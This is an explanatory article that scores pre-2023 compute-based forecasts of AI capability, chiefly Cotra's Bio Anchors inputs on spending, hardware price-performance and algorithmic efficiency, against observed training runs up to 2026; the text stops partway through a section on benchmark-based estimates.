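# How Compute-Based Predictions of AI Capability Made Before 2023 Fared Against Outcomes

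## How compute forecasts are built and scored

Compute-based forecasting uses the amount of arithmetic that developers can afford for training to predict when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given level of ability. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing tied his prediction about machine conversation to the memory that computers would have in about fifty years. Later, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared the speed of computers with estimates of the speed of the brain. The method became more elaborate in 2020, when Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report now usually called Bio Anchors. By late 2026, enough time has passed to compare many of these predictions with outcomes.

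### What training compute is

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, developers feed it examples (for a language model, stretches of text whose next word it has to predict), measure how wrong its output is, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many times. Each repetition consists of additions and multiplications, known as floating-point operations (FLOP), and the total number across all repetitions is the model's training compute. FLOP per second (FLOP/s), by contrast, measures hardware speed.

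Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes. Lukas Finnveden used this rule in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a 2020 post that projected how larger language models would score on tests. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022. Forecasters compare such figures in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, and PaLM used about 0.9 OOM more compute than GPT-3.

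*Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to Cotra's report by the research group Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI, lists several reasons to base forecasts on compute. Compute has a unit of measurement, which data and algorithms lack. Many of the designs behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough compute to run them. The compute in use had also grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012. The most persuasive evidence came from GPT-3, which was more than ten times the size of any earlier network and, according to Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, did not run into the diminishing returns that many had expected. Researchers were also fitting scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. If those formulas hold, a compute forecast provides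 much of what is needed to forecast ability.

Much depends on that condition, and Epoch AI asked in its guide whether compute would remain the main bottleneck even a decade ahead. Training compute is also only a partial measure of what developers spend. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu reported in March 2026, in a piece listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that final training runs account for a minority of spending on research and development compute. Training compute also excludes test-time compute, which a finished model uses to produce an answer.

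### From dollars to a date

What a developer can put into one training run depends on the budget and on the price of computation. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* keeps the two apart because hardware gets cheaper: the same number of FLOP costs less each year, so the dollar figure is the better guide to how much somebody is willing to spend. Algorithmic progress comes in as a third factor. A developer who finds a way to reach the same performance with half the FLOP is in much the same position as one whose compute has doubled, so forecasters multiply the gain in and call the product effective compute:

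E(t) = S(t) × P(t) × A(t)

Here S(t) is spending on the largest training run in year t, in dollars. P(t) is price-performance, the FLOP that one dollar buys. A(t) is the efficiency of that year's algorithms relative to a base year. A company that spends $100 million at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar gets 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since the base year, its effective compute is 10²⁷ FLOP.

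The forecast date is the first year in which E(t) ≥ R, where R, the compute threshold, is the amount of compute the capability would need with base-year algorithms. Forecasters have estimated R in two main ways.

One way to estimate the training compute a capability requires is by analogy with biology. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated this requirement, R, for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For the hypotheses she trusted most, she multiplied the compute a model would need to match one second of human thought by the length of a training trial, measured in seconds of such thought, and by the number of trials. Her R was a probability distribution, so she could calculate the probability that somebody could afford enough compute by a given year.

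Finnveden used test scores instead. He plotted the scores of eight GPT-3 models of different sizes against their prediction error, extended the curves, and used a scaling law to translate prediction error into compute. R is the compute at which a curve reaches a chosen score. He warned that such extrapolations become much less reliable the further they run, and that many of the tests would probably remain unsolved after the next hundredfold increase in compute, so the most interesting predictions were also the least reliable.

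Either way, the formula estimates when a capability becomes affordable, which may not be when somebody builds it. Cotra thought her model's probabilities were too high for early years, because obstacles such as regulation might cause delays, and too low for distant years, because researchers would probably have found other ways to achieve the capability by then.

### Growth rates and thresholds

Effective compute is the product of spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency, so its logarithm is the sum of theirs. If each factor grows by a steady number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, the three rates add up to one growth rate, g. If today's effective compute is G OOMs below the threshold, reaching it takes G / g years.

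Take an invented case in which the gap is 6 OOMs. Growth of 0.4 OOM a year closes it in 15 years, and growth of 1.0 OOM a year closes it in 6. Now suppose that the forecaster has the threshold wrong by half an OOM, a factor of about three, in either direction:

| True gap | Years at 0.4 OOM a year | Years at 1.0 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 OOMs | 13.75 | 5.5 |
| 6 OOMs | 15 | 6 |
| 6.5 OOMs | 16.25 | 6.5 |

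The threshold error moves the date by at most 15 months, while the growth error moves it by nine years. The growth error has a larger effect because it accumulates every year, whereas the threshold error stays the same size. A forecast that assumes growth of 0.4 OOMs per year when the true rate is 1.0 is off by 0.6 OOMs after one year and by 3.6 OOMs, a factor of about 4,000, after six.

Both rates in the example are plausible. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that after 2025 spending would double every two years, the price of compute would halve every two and a half, and algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three. Together these give about 0.4 OOM of growth a year. The faster rate is close to the 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* takes from Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025.

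Threshold errors can still be large. The median estimates for Cotra's separate biological analogies run from about 10²⁸ to about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Astral Codex Ten plays down one source of that spread, the dispute over whether AI must learn from trials lasting seconds or years, because it is small compared with twelve OOMs of growth. The short-trial and long-trial medians are about 5 OOMs apart, which is five years of growth at 1.0 OOM a year but more than twelve at 0.4. Playing down the dispute therefore seems right at the fast rate but too hasty at the slow one, so a forecaster who expects slow growth has more reason to worry about the threshold.

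Forecasts made in 2022 show how much growth rates matter. That year the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people, 80 of them "superforecasters" with strong records in earlier contests, predicted risks and the trends behind them. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and kept her threshold distribution. The median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar attributes most of the shift to two rates, though starting values also differed. The halving time of compute prices was 4.1 years against Cotra's 2.5, and the doubling time of spending, which mattered more, was 8.4 years against her 2.5, after allowing for the later slowdown in her model. Over 25 years, spending grows about 1,000-fold if it doubles every 2.5 years and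 about 8-fold if it doubles every 8.4 years.

### How to score a forecast

For inputs such as spending or training compute, the natural measure is the signed error in orders of magnitude, log₁₀(outcome ÷ forecast). If the forecast was 10²⁵ FLOP and the outcome was 10²⁶, the error is +1. A positive error means the outcome exceeded the forecast. An error of +1 over two years is worse than the same error over six, so the lead time should be reported with the error.

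Errors on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are measured in percentage points, again as outcome minus forecast. The size of the error depends on the scale the forecaster used. Finnveden rescaled every score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 100, which turns a raw 70% on a four-option test into 60. Errors on dates are measured in years. When a forecast underestimates progress, its error is positive in orders of magnitude (OOMs) but negative in years, because the event came earlier than predicted.

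A forecast's error can be split into the part due to its compute estimate and the part due to the curve that converts compute into a score. For example, suppose a forecaster expected 10²⁵ FLOP by 2024 and used a fitted curve to predict a score of 50%, but developers reached 10²⁶ FLOP and 80%. If the forecaster's curve gives 65% at 10²⁶ FLOP, then 15 of the 30 missing points come from underestimating compute and the other 15 from the curve. The two errors need different fixes, and they can be separated only if the forecaster published the curve. Finnveden's projection mainly tests the step from compute to score, and the XPT's questions about spending and prices test the inputs to compute.

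Forecasters' estimates of a model's inputs should not be combined into a forecast that none of them made. For example, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when it uses superforecasters' inputs. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance, under a definition based on economic growth.

Forecasts whose dates have not arrived cannot yet be scored against outcomes. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalled her 2020 position as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Events in 2026 cannot settle the 2050 figure. Even in 2036, one outcome will be weak evidence, since events with a 15% chance do happen and calibration can be judged only over many forecasts. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, reads the method as setting limits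 on the date. On his reading, a miss on the median counts for less than it would against a forecast of a specific year. A forecaster's later change of mind shows what that person came to believe, but it is no substitute for an outcome.

Forecasts of inputs can be checked sooner. Those that are too low can be proved wrong before their target date, because the record for the most expensive training run can only rise. Hadshar notes that by 2023 the largest run had already passed the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2024. Overestimates take longer to identify; a forecast of a $1 billion run by 2025 could not fail until 2025 was over. Interim scoring will therefore reveal underestimates before overestimates, and will tend to make forecasters look more cautious than they were.

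Errors can also cancel. Suppose a forecaster estimates that a milestone is 4 OOMs away and that growth is 0.4 OOM a year, when the true figures are 6 and 0.6. Both pairs of numbers give ten years, but the errors cancel only for that milestone. For one 3 OOMs away, the same forecaster would predict seven and a half years when the truth is five. Something like this may have helped Bio Anchors. Astral Codex Ten notes that its highest and lowest thresholds offset each other, leaving an average close to the most plausible one, but leaves open whether that was good method or luck. So a correct date earns full credit only if the numbers behind it were also about right.

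### The forecasts

The end of 2022 is a sensible cutoff because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November of that year, and the money and attention that followed gave forecasters new information. After that, a forecast of large training budgets in 2024 partly restated current news. The XPT closed on 31 October 2022, shortly before the cutoff. Ending there also leaves almost four years of outcomes to compare with the forecasts.

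The list also includes Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 wrote a year-by-year scenario running to 2026. Others on it are researchers who argued in 2020 and 2021 that further progress by scaling would cost too much.

| Forecaster | Date | Quantity projected | Prediction | Scorable by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | Computer memory | In about 50 years, machines that often pass as human in five minutes of typed conversation | Yes |
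| Moravec | 1988, revised 1999 | Computer speed against the brain's | Human-level AI in 2010; later 2040 | First date only |
| Kurzweil | About 2000 | Computer speed against the brain's | Human-level AI in the late 2020s | Not quite |
| Legg | About 2000 | Computer speed against the brain's | Human-level AI in the late 2020s | Not quite |
| Cotra | 2020 | Spending, prices, algorithms, compute threshold | Transformative AI, median about 2050 | Inputs yes, date no |
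| Finnveden | 2020 | Benchmark scores against compute | Scores of models larger than GPT-3 | Yes, where developers report scores |
| Scaling pessimists | 2020–21 | Compute needed for better scores | Costs too high for scaling alone | Yes |
| Kokotajlo | 2021 | Model size, cost and use | Events of each year to 2026 | Mostly |
| Cotra | 2022 | As in 2020, updated | Transformative AI, median 2040 | Inputs yes, date no |
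| XPT | 2022 | Spending, prices, algorithms, benchmark scores | Values for 2024, 2030 and later | Near dates only |

These are the forecasts people remember, partly because of how they turned out. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the source of the dates for Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg, credits the brain-based method with a "surprisingly good track record", judged against what their contemporaries "probably would have said". That comparison is a guess. The post links elsewhere to a survey of older AI predictions, but does not use it to check the three men against their contemporaries. Moravec also gave two dates, 2010, which passed without human-level AI, and 2040, which still looks plausible. Selection makes pessimists look worse too, since people are more likely to quote a confident "this will never scale" after it has failed. A list like this can show how and where particular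 arguments failed, but not how often compute forecasts in general were right, because it leaves out the forgotten ones.

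## Forecasts of spending and hardware prices

Spending and price-performance together determine how much physical compute goes into the largest training run. Cotra published a forecast for each in 2020, so we can check whether an accurate forecast of total compute came from accurate forecasts of both.

### Cotra's assumptions in 2020

Cotra assumed that one dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that prices would then halve every two and a half years. The historical data allowed a wide range of halving times. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) gives a long-run trend of tenfold improvement about every four years (a halving time of about 1.2 years) and a recent trend of tenfold improvement every 10 to 16 years (a halving time of three to five years).

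Cotra's forecast fell between the slow recent trend and the fast earlier one, and Hadshar quotes her reasons. Cotra thought the slow trend probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the fast trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of hardware, so she did not want to project a slow decade over most of a century. She also expected a one-time sixfold gain within five to ten years from chips designed for deep learning. About a factor of three would come from spending less on moving data around the chip, and a factor of two from doing arithmetic with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. She had not interviewed any hardware experts about this, and she called the price forecasts the part of her report "most likely to be knowably mistaken".

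She assumed that somebody would complete a $1 billion training run by 2025. She started from AlphaStar, the program DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft II, which took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and, on her figures, about $1 million. Getting from $1 million to $1 billion in five years takes ten doublings, or one every six months. She thought this matched the recent pace and that companies such as Google could afford it. She also forecast a run of at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one of at least $80 million by the end of 2021. These forecasts covered secret models as well as published ones, since she expected a delay between finishing a large run and announcing it.

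For the years after 2025, she stopped extending a trend and estimated what a company would pay in 2040 if it had a real prospect of building transformative AI. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and she guessed that a large technology company could borrow another 10% to 50% of its market value. A project of several hundred billion dollars was therefore plausible. She estimated that the whole project would cost two to ten times as much as the compute for the final run, which left about $100 billion for that compute. A hundredfold rise over 15 years is a doubling every 2.3 years, which she rounded to two. Spending would then grow more slowly until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a cap she chose by comparison with the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

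### The largest run of 2025

Cotra's two figures multiply to a single forecast:

$1 billion × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that xAI's Grok 3, the most compute-intensive model as of July 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes the signed error zero. Estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released that month, are about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would make the error +0.1 OOM.

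The estimates are too uncertain to establish such a close match. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* works from the number of chips instead. It estimates that Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were trained on about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, possibly using about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or about twice as many if the developers used 8-bit numbers. On that basis, the error is between −0.1 and +0.2 orders of magnitude, which is still very good for a five-year forecast of a quantity that grew more than a thousandfold.

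What xAI paid is harder to pin down, but a rough figure follows from the price of the chips. Berg and Ho give the H100's price-performance as 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price. Turning that into FLOP per dollar takes three more assumptions: how much of a chip's top speed training achieves, how much of the budget goes on things other than hardware, and how long the chips last. Berg and Ho use 40% of top speed and 20% of the budget, and they write off chips over four years, or about 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds:

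2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 0.4 × 0.8 × 1.26 × 10⁸ ≈ 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar

In its 2023 study of training costs, Epoch AI assumed that developers replace chips after two years, which halves the result. Applied to a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the two lifetimes give these outcomes, with signed errors in OOMs against Cotra's 4 × 10¹⁷ and $1 billion:

| Chip lifetime | FLOP per dollar | Error on price-performance | Cost of the run | Error on spending |
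|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | +0.05 | $900 million | −0.05 |
| Four years | 8.9 × 10¹⁷ | +0.35 | $450 million | −0.35 |

Cotra's two errors cancelled. She expected developers to spend more than they did and each dollar to buy less compute than it did. The errors cancel exactly only because Grok 3's compute happens to equal the product of her two forecasts, but on these assumptions neither forecast was off by much more than a factor of two. Four years seems the better guess for the life of a chip, since developers can move older hardware to smaller jobs, so the lower cost is probably nearer the truth. That would mean nobody had quite reached a $1 billion run by mid-2025. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, whose median for the end of 2024 was $35 million, underestimated spending by far more than Cotra overestimated it.

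Her rate of price decline also looks sound. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that FLOP/s per dollar doubles every 2.07 years for the graphics processors (GPUs) that researchers typically use for machine learning, and every 2.95 years for the top GPUs at any given time. Using either figure instead of her 2.5 years changes a five-year forecast by only about 0.1 OOM. Much of that data predates 2020, so the comparison tests her reading of the past more than her forecast. Berg and Ho more recently assumed an improvement of 1.3 times a year, which is a doubling time of 2.6 years.

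Cotra's spending forecasts for earlier years were less accurate than her forecast for 2025. Her figures imply a price of roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2022. At that price PaLM, which Google published in April 2022, cost about $12 million, well short of the $80 million run she expected by the end of 2021. GPT-4 did reach that level, since Berg and Ho's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies about $100 million at the same price. *Slowdown After 2028* dates its main training phase to 2022, but OpenAI released it only in March 2023, so anyone who judged Cotra by published models at the end of 2022 would have concluded that she had badly overestimated spending. She had warned about this kind of delay. Her forecasts were perhaps a year early in the middle of the period and nearly right at the end.

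### The 2022 revisions

In August 2022 Cotra revised both inputs. She raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar in 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to about 3.8 × 10¹⁸, nearly tenfold, to correct three mistakes she thought she had made. She had based the estimate on Nvidia's V100, which was already being replaced in 2020 by the A100, a chip that delivered two to three times as many FLOP per dollar. She had used the public rental price, while large companies paid a half to a third of that. She had also assumed that training would run at a third of a chip's top speed, and developers were by then getting about half. Together these corrections give a factor of between 6 and 13.5, so her increase of about 9.5 times is near the middle of the range.

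Her view on spending shifted slightly in the other direction. Technology shares had fallen sharply, and she now thought a $1 billion training run by 2025 was "a little less likely", but she gave no new figure. At the new hardware price, $1 billion would buy 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost ten times Grok 3's total, for an error of −1.0. Even the more conservative $300 million that Hadshar also attributes to her would buy 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, for an error of about −0.4.

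Whether the new price forecast was an improvement depends on how one counts operations and prices. Against the H100 figures above, Cotra's 2022 forecast of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar is four to nine times too high, and the original number was closer. Hadshar reached the opposite verdict in 2023. Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar at that time already lay outside the superforecasters' 90% interval, and Hadshar concluded that Cotra's 2022 figure was bound to prove more accurate than theirs. Two conventions could close most of the gap between that figure and the H100's. Counting 8-bit operations doubles the H100's FLOP per dollar, and a 50% discount for a large buyer doubles it again. With both, the four-year figure becomes about 3.6 × 10¹⁸, close to Cotra's.

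Under those conventions, hardware delivers 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, so a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs only about $110 million, and the $1 billion forecast is almost 1 OOM too high. The forecast of total compute is still right, but only because a large overestimate of spending offsets a large underestimate of FLOP per dollar. The physical-compute forecast for 2025 was therefore accurate under either set of conventions, but the accuracy of its two parts depends on accounting choices that move each of them by up to 0.6 OOM.

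### How fast compute grew

Cotra's forecast of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2025 is 1,300 times Finnveden's figure for GPT-3, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. That is an increase of 3.1 orders of magnitude in five years, or growth of 4.2 times a year.

Observed growth was close to that. Astral Codex Ten reports 3.6 times a year for 2020 to 2025, and Berg and Ho treat 4 times a year as the existing trend. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* estimates about 3.55 times a year for 2022 to 2026 by comparing the systems on which companies train their largest models. The agreement between the first two figures is weaker evidence because Astral Codex Ten's figure comes from Epoch AI's data and Berg and Ho published their piece at Epoch AI. The forum post's calculation starts from chip counts, so it is at least a partly separate check.

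Astral Codex Ten also calls Cotra "pretty close" on spending and on FLOP per dollar, and notes that she left out the length of training runs, which grew over the period. That omission matters less here because Cotra priced compute by the hour of rental, so a longer run on the same chips counts as more spending in her model.

Cotra's forecast looks especially good next to the best-known growth estimate of the time. In *AI and Compute*, a May 2018 blog post, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI plotted the largest training runs since 2012 and found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown about 11.5 times a year. (Hadshar gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.) Amodei was later one of the technical advisors whose discussions led to Cotra's report. She cited the post in support of her $1 billion figure but assumed much slower growth than it described.

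Amodei and Hernandez described past growth and did not forecast as far as 2025, so the following extrapolation is not theirs. If the largest run of mid-2018 took about 10²³ FLOP, a round number near AlphaStar's total, then doubling every 3.4 months would give 24.7 doublings by mid-2025, a 27-million-fold increase. The largest run would then take 2.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 3.8 OOMs more than Grok 3, and would cost about $3 trillion at 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. With Hadshar's doubling time of 3.6 months, the excess falls to 3.4 OOMs, so a six-day difference in doubling time changes the projected compute by a factor of two and a half.

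The trend had broken long before 2025. One team in the 2022 tournament calculated that a training run in 2021 would have had to cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion to stay on it, whereas GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. Hadshar cites a later analysis with more data that found a doubling time of about six months. The 2018 figure was roughly right for 2012 to 2018, when researchers were moving from a few chips to thousands, but forecasts that extrapolated it would have been wrong within three years.

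In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser published a report, also called *AI and Compute*, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They argued that the 3.4-month doubling trend could not last because the cost would exceed any budget, chips would run short, and engineers would struggle to make so many chips work together on one model. They concluded that AI could not rely on ever more computing power alone over the next decade.

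This was correct about the 3.4-month trend, though growth had already slowed by the time they published. It is harder to defend as a claim about what came next. Epoch AI cites their report alongside Cotra's as predicting that spending growth would slow greatly during the 2020s. If compute grew fourfold a year while price-performance improved 1.3 times, spending on the largest run roughly tripled every year, or grew by about 0.5 OOM. Their argument gives no level of compute for a particular year, so it has no signed error in OOMs, but its direction was wrong up to 2025. The constraints they listed were real, but companies overcame them by paying for much larger clusters.

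In January 2023, too late to be scored here, an Epoch AI report found that the cost of the largest systems had grown by only about 0.2 OOM a year since 2015. Its author used the same rate for the years after 2025, starting from a best guess of $380 million for the largest run of that year, with a 90% interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion. The starting figure has held up well and is slightly below the lower of the two cost estimates for Grok 3. The growth rate came from a sample that included AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind Go programs so expensive for their time that later models looked cheap by comparison. The author acknowledged this but still thought that spending on large systems had slowed.

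### After 2025

The part of Cotra's physical-compute forecast that now looks wrong is the part she did not take from a trend. Her later rates for spending and prices together make training compute grow by only 0.27 OOM a year, or 1.9 times. Her model therefore has growth dropping by more than half just as the period she forecast so well comes to an end:

| Estimate | Period | Growth in training compute per year |
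|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez, trend | 2012–2018 | 11.5 times |
| Cotra, implied | 2020–2025 | 4.2 times |
| Astral Codex Ten, observed | 2020–2025 | 3.6 times |
| *Slowdown After 2028*, observed and planned | 2022–2026 | 3.55 times |
| Cotra, assumed | After 2025 | 1.9 times |

If training compute grew 1.9 times a year, as Cotra forecast, the largest run of 2026 would take about 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost $1.4 billion. *Slowdown After 2028* expected OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026, enough for a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That figure is consistent with running the whole system for about 100 days at 40% of its top speed. If OpenAI makes such a run, Cotra's forecast will have an error of +0.7 orders of magnitude after one year.

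Most of that error would come from spending. Berg and Ho assume that price-performance improves by 1.3 times between 2025 and 2026. On that assumption, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would cost $3.5 billion if chips last four years and $6.9 billion if they last two. The error on spending would be +0.4 or +0.7, respectively, and the error on price-performance would be +0.3 or close to zero. Unlike in 2025, the two errors would have the same sign and add up.

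The existence of a data centre that could support a run of that size doesn't show that anybody has completed one. Berg and Ho point out that very large runs need smaller trial runs first, which take time however much money is available, and they suggest this is part of why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than expected. A more cautious test applies the existing trend of fourfold annual growth to Grok 3's total, which gives 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 2026 and an error of +0.3. On either estimate, the forecast is too low, and the error should grow. Epoch AI has looked at whether fourfold annual growth could continue until a run reaches about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP around the end of the decade. Cotra's assumptions give roughly 10²⁸ FLOP for 2030, so if the trend holds until then, her forecast will be about 1.5 OOMs too low.

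Cotra's own evidence allowed for faster growth in spending. She noted in 2020 that the largest technology companies could quickly commit tens of billions of dollars to a project that looked lucrative enough, yet her projected spending does not reach $10 billion until about 2032. It grows slowly because she fixed the 2040 budget at $100 billion and drew a smooth curve back to 2025. This is a reasonable way to find out when money would run short, but a poor way to estimate how soon companies would spend what they already had. Cotra also assumed that companies in 2040 would be pursuing a transformative model, an incentive that might have appeared much earlier.

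Total spending has moved well ahead of that curve. In 2025, Berg and Ho extrapolated Nvidia's revenue and projected that buyers in the United States would spend an average of about $230 billion a year on AI hardware over the following years. That is almost exactly 1% of American GDP in 2021, the level at which Cotra capped spending on a single training run, and her model reaches it only in the early 2040s. However, national purchases are spread across many companies, and each chip does years of work besides one training run. Berg and Ho estimate that putting all of the country's AI compute under one organisation would give the largest project only four to five times as much as it has. The purchases therefore do not show that a single run will reach her cap early, but they do make it hard to explain a slowdown right after 2025 by a lack of money.

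## Algorithmic progress and compute used after pretraining

Cotra's forecast of the physical compute in the largest training run of 2025 was close to right. But her model used effective compute, which also depends on algorithmic efficiency. Researchers infer this efficiency from the performance of trained models, and their central estimates of its growth for language models range from a factor of about 2 to about 6 per year. Even the lowest is well above the factor of 1.2 to 1.4 per year that Cotra assumed.

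### Measuring progress at a fixed level of performance

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by picking a performance level that an older model reached, such as a test score, and finding how few FLOP newer methods need to reach it. If the old method needs C FLOP and the new one needs C ÷ f, the gain is a factor of f. If the required FLOP halves every T months, the annual gain is a factor of 2^(12/T), which is 2 for a halving time of 12 months and about 2.8 for 8 months.

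Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this method to AlexNet, the image classifier that set off a wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. They retrained AlexNet and a series of later designs on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and counted the FLOP each design needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. By 2019 the best design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times fewer FLOP, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as many operations per pass. The FLOP required therefore halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

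The 44-fold gain in training efficiency is sensitive to how the models were trained. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly often raised the measured efficiency of newer designs by two to four times.

The same paper also reports much faster rates. The compute needed to match a 2014 translation system fell 61-fold in three years, a halving every six months. The halving time was four months for Go and 25 days for the video game Dota 2, though each of those two figures covers a year or less and comes from a single research group.

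Hernandez and Brown thought the 44-fold figure probably understated progress even on images. Their method measures progress only after someone has built a model with the capability in question, and the biggest reduction in compute may have happened by then. For example, the method would leave out any reduction that came with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. They estimated that scaling up an older game-playing program to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more.

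### Cotra's halving times

Cotra started from the 16-month halving time, a 13-month halving time for linear programming (a type of optimisation problem), and a range of 13 to 36 months that the AI researcher Paul Christiano drew from Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six fields. She then lengthened these estimates.

She gave three reasons. First, image classification and linear programming are narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which large groups of researchers can optimise directly. Second, nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers could reduce the compute needed for one only by working on proxies, such as image classifiers or language models. Third, a transformative model might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control, before its total compute requirement halved. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how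 far to adjust, and that some readers would want to adjust the other way.

She set a separate halving time for each of her biological analogies, and capped the total improvement available after 2020:

| Basis of the threshold | Halving time | Cap on improvement | Years to reach the cap at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in a human brain from birth to adulthood | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs | 23 |
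| Brain-sized model, short training trials | 3 years | 2 OOMs | 20 |
| Model with as much information as the human genome | 3 years | 3 OOMs | 30 |
| Brain-sized model, medium trials | 2 years | 3 OOMs | 20 |
| Brain-sized model, long trials | 2 years | 4 OOMs | 27 |
| Computation in all animal brains during evolution | 2 years | 5 OOMs | 33 |

The last column is calculated from her figures. She assumed faster and longer progress where the threshold was higher, which makes some sense because a requirement that starts 13 orders of magnitude higher has more room to fall.

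Cotra acknowledged that she had done "very little research" into algorithmic trends and had spent less time thinking about them than about any of the other three main components of her model. Astral Codex Ten credits Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research with guessing, based on two more years of data, that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. Hobbhahn also objected that she had entered the halving times as single numbers instead of distributions, which made the model's dates look more certain than they should have.

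### Later estimates

In December 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu also studied ImageNet in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, but used published results instead of retraining models. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's accuracy from its training compute, training data and year of publication, then measured algorithmic progress by converting the effect of the year into compute. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The slow end of that interval is almost exactly Cotra's fastest rate, so the image data alone did not rule it out.

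Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for text. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all scored on how well they predict the next word in standard collections such as Wikipedia articles, and fitted an extended scaling law:

L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

Here L is prediction error, and A, B, α and β are constants. N_eff and D_eff are the number of parameters and the amount of training data, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication year. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two factors' growth rates. The compute needed for a given prediction error halved about every 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. The ten best of about 90 versions of the formula together gave much the same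 answer with a wider interval. Epoch AI's figure of 3 times a year, which Astral Codex Ten compares with 1.3 for Cotra, is close to the 2.8 estimated here.

Extended over nine years, the rate implies a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues were wary of that number because no comparison in their data shows so large a gain. Their method also struggles to separate the effects of algorithms and compute, because both improved at once. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the estimate about tenfold. Over a decade, that would lower the annual gain from roughly 2.7-fold to 2.2-fold, and Cotra's figure would still be far too low.

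The highest of the main estimates comes from a later paper that shares one author, Anson Ho, with the 2024 study: Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, on which each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when the two are equal. Then they related capability to training compute, F:

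C = k × ln F + b

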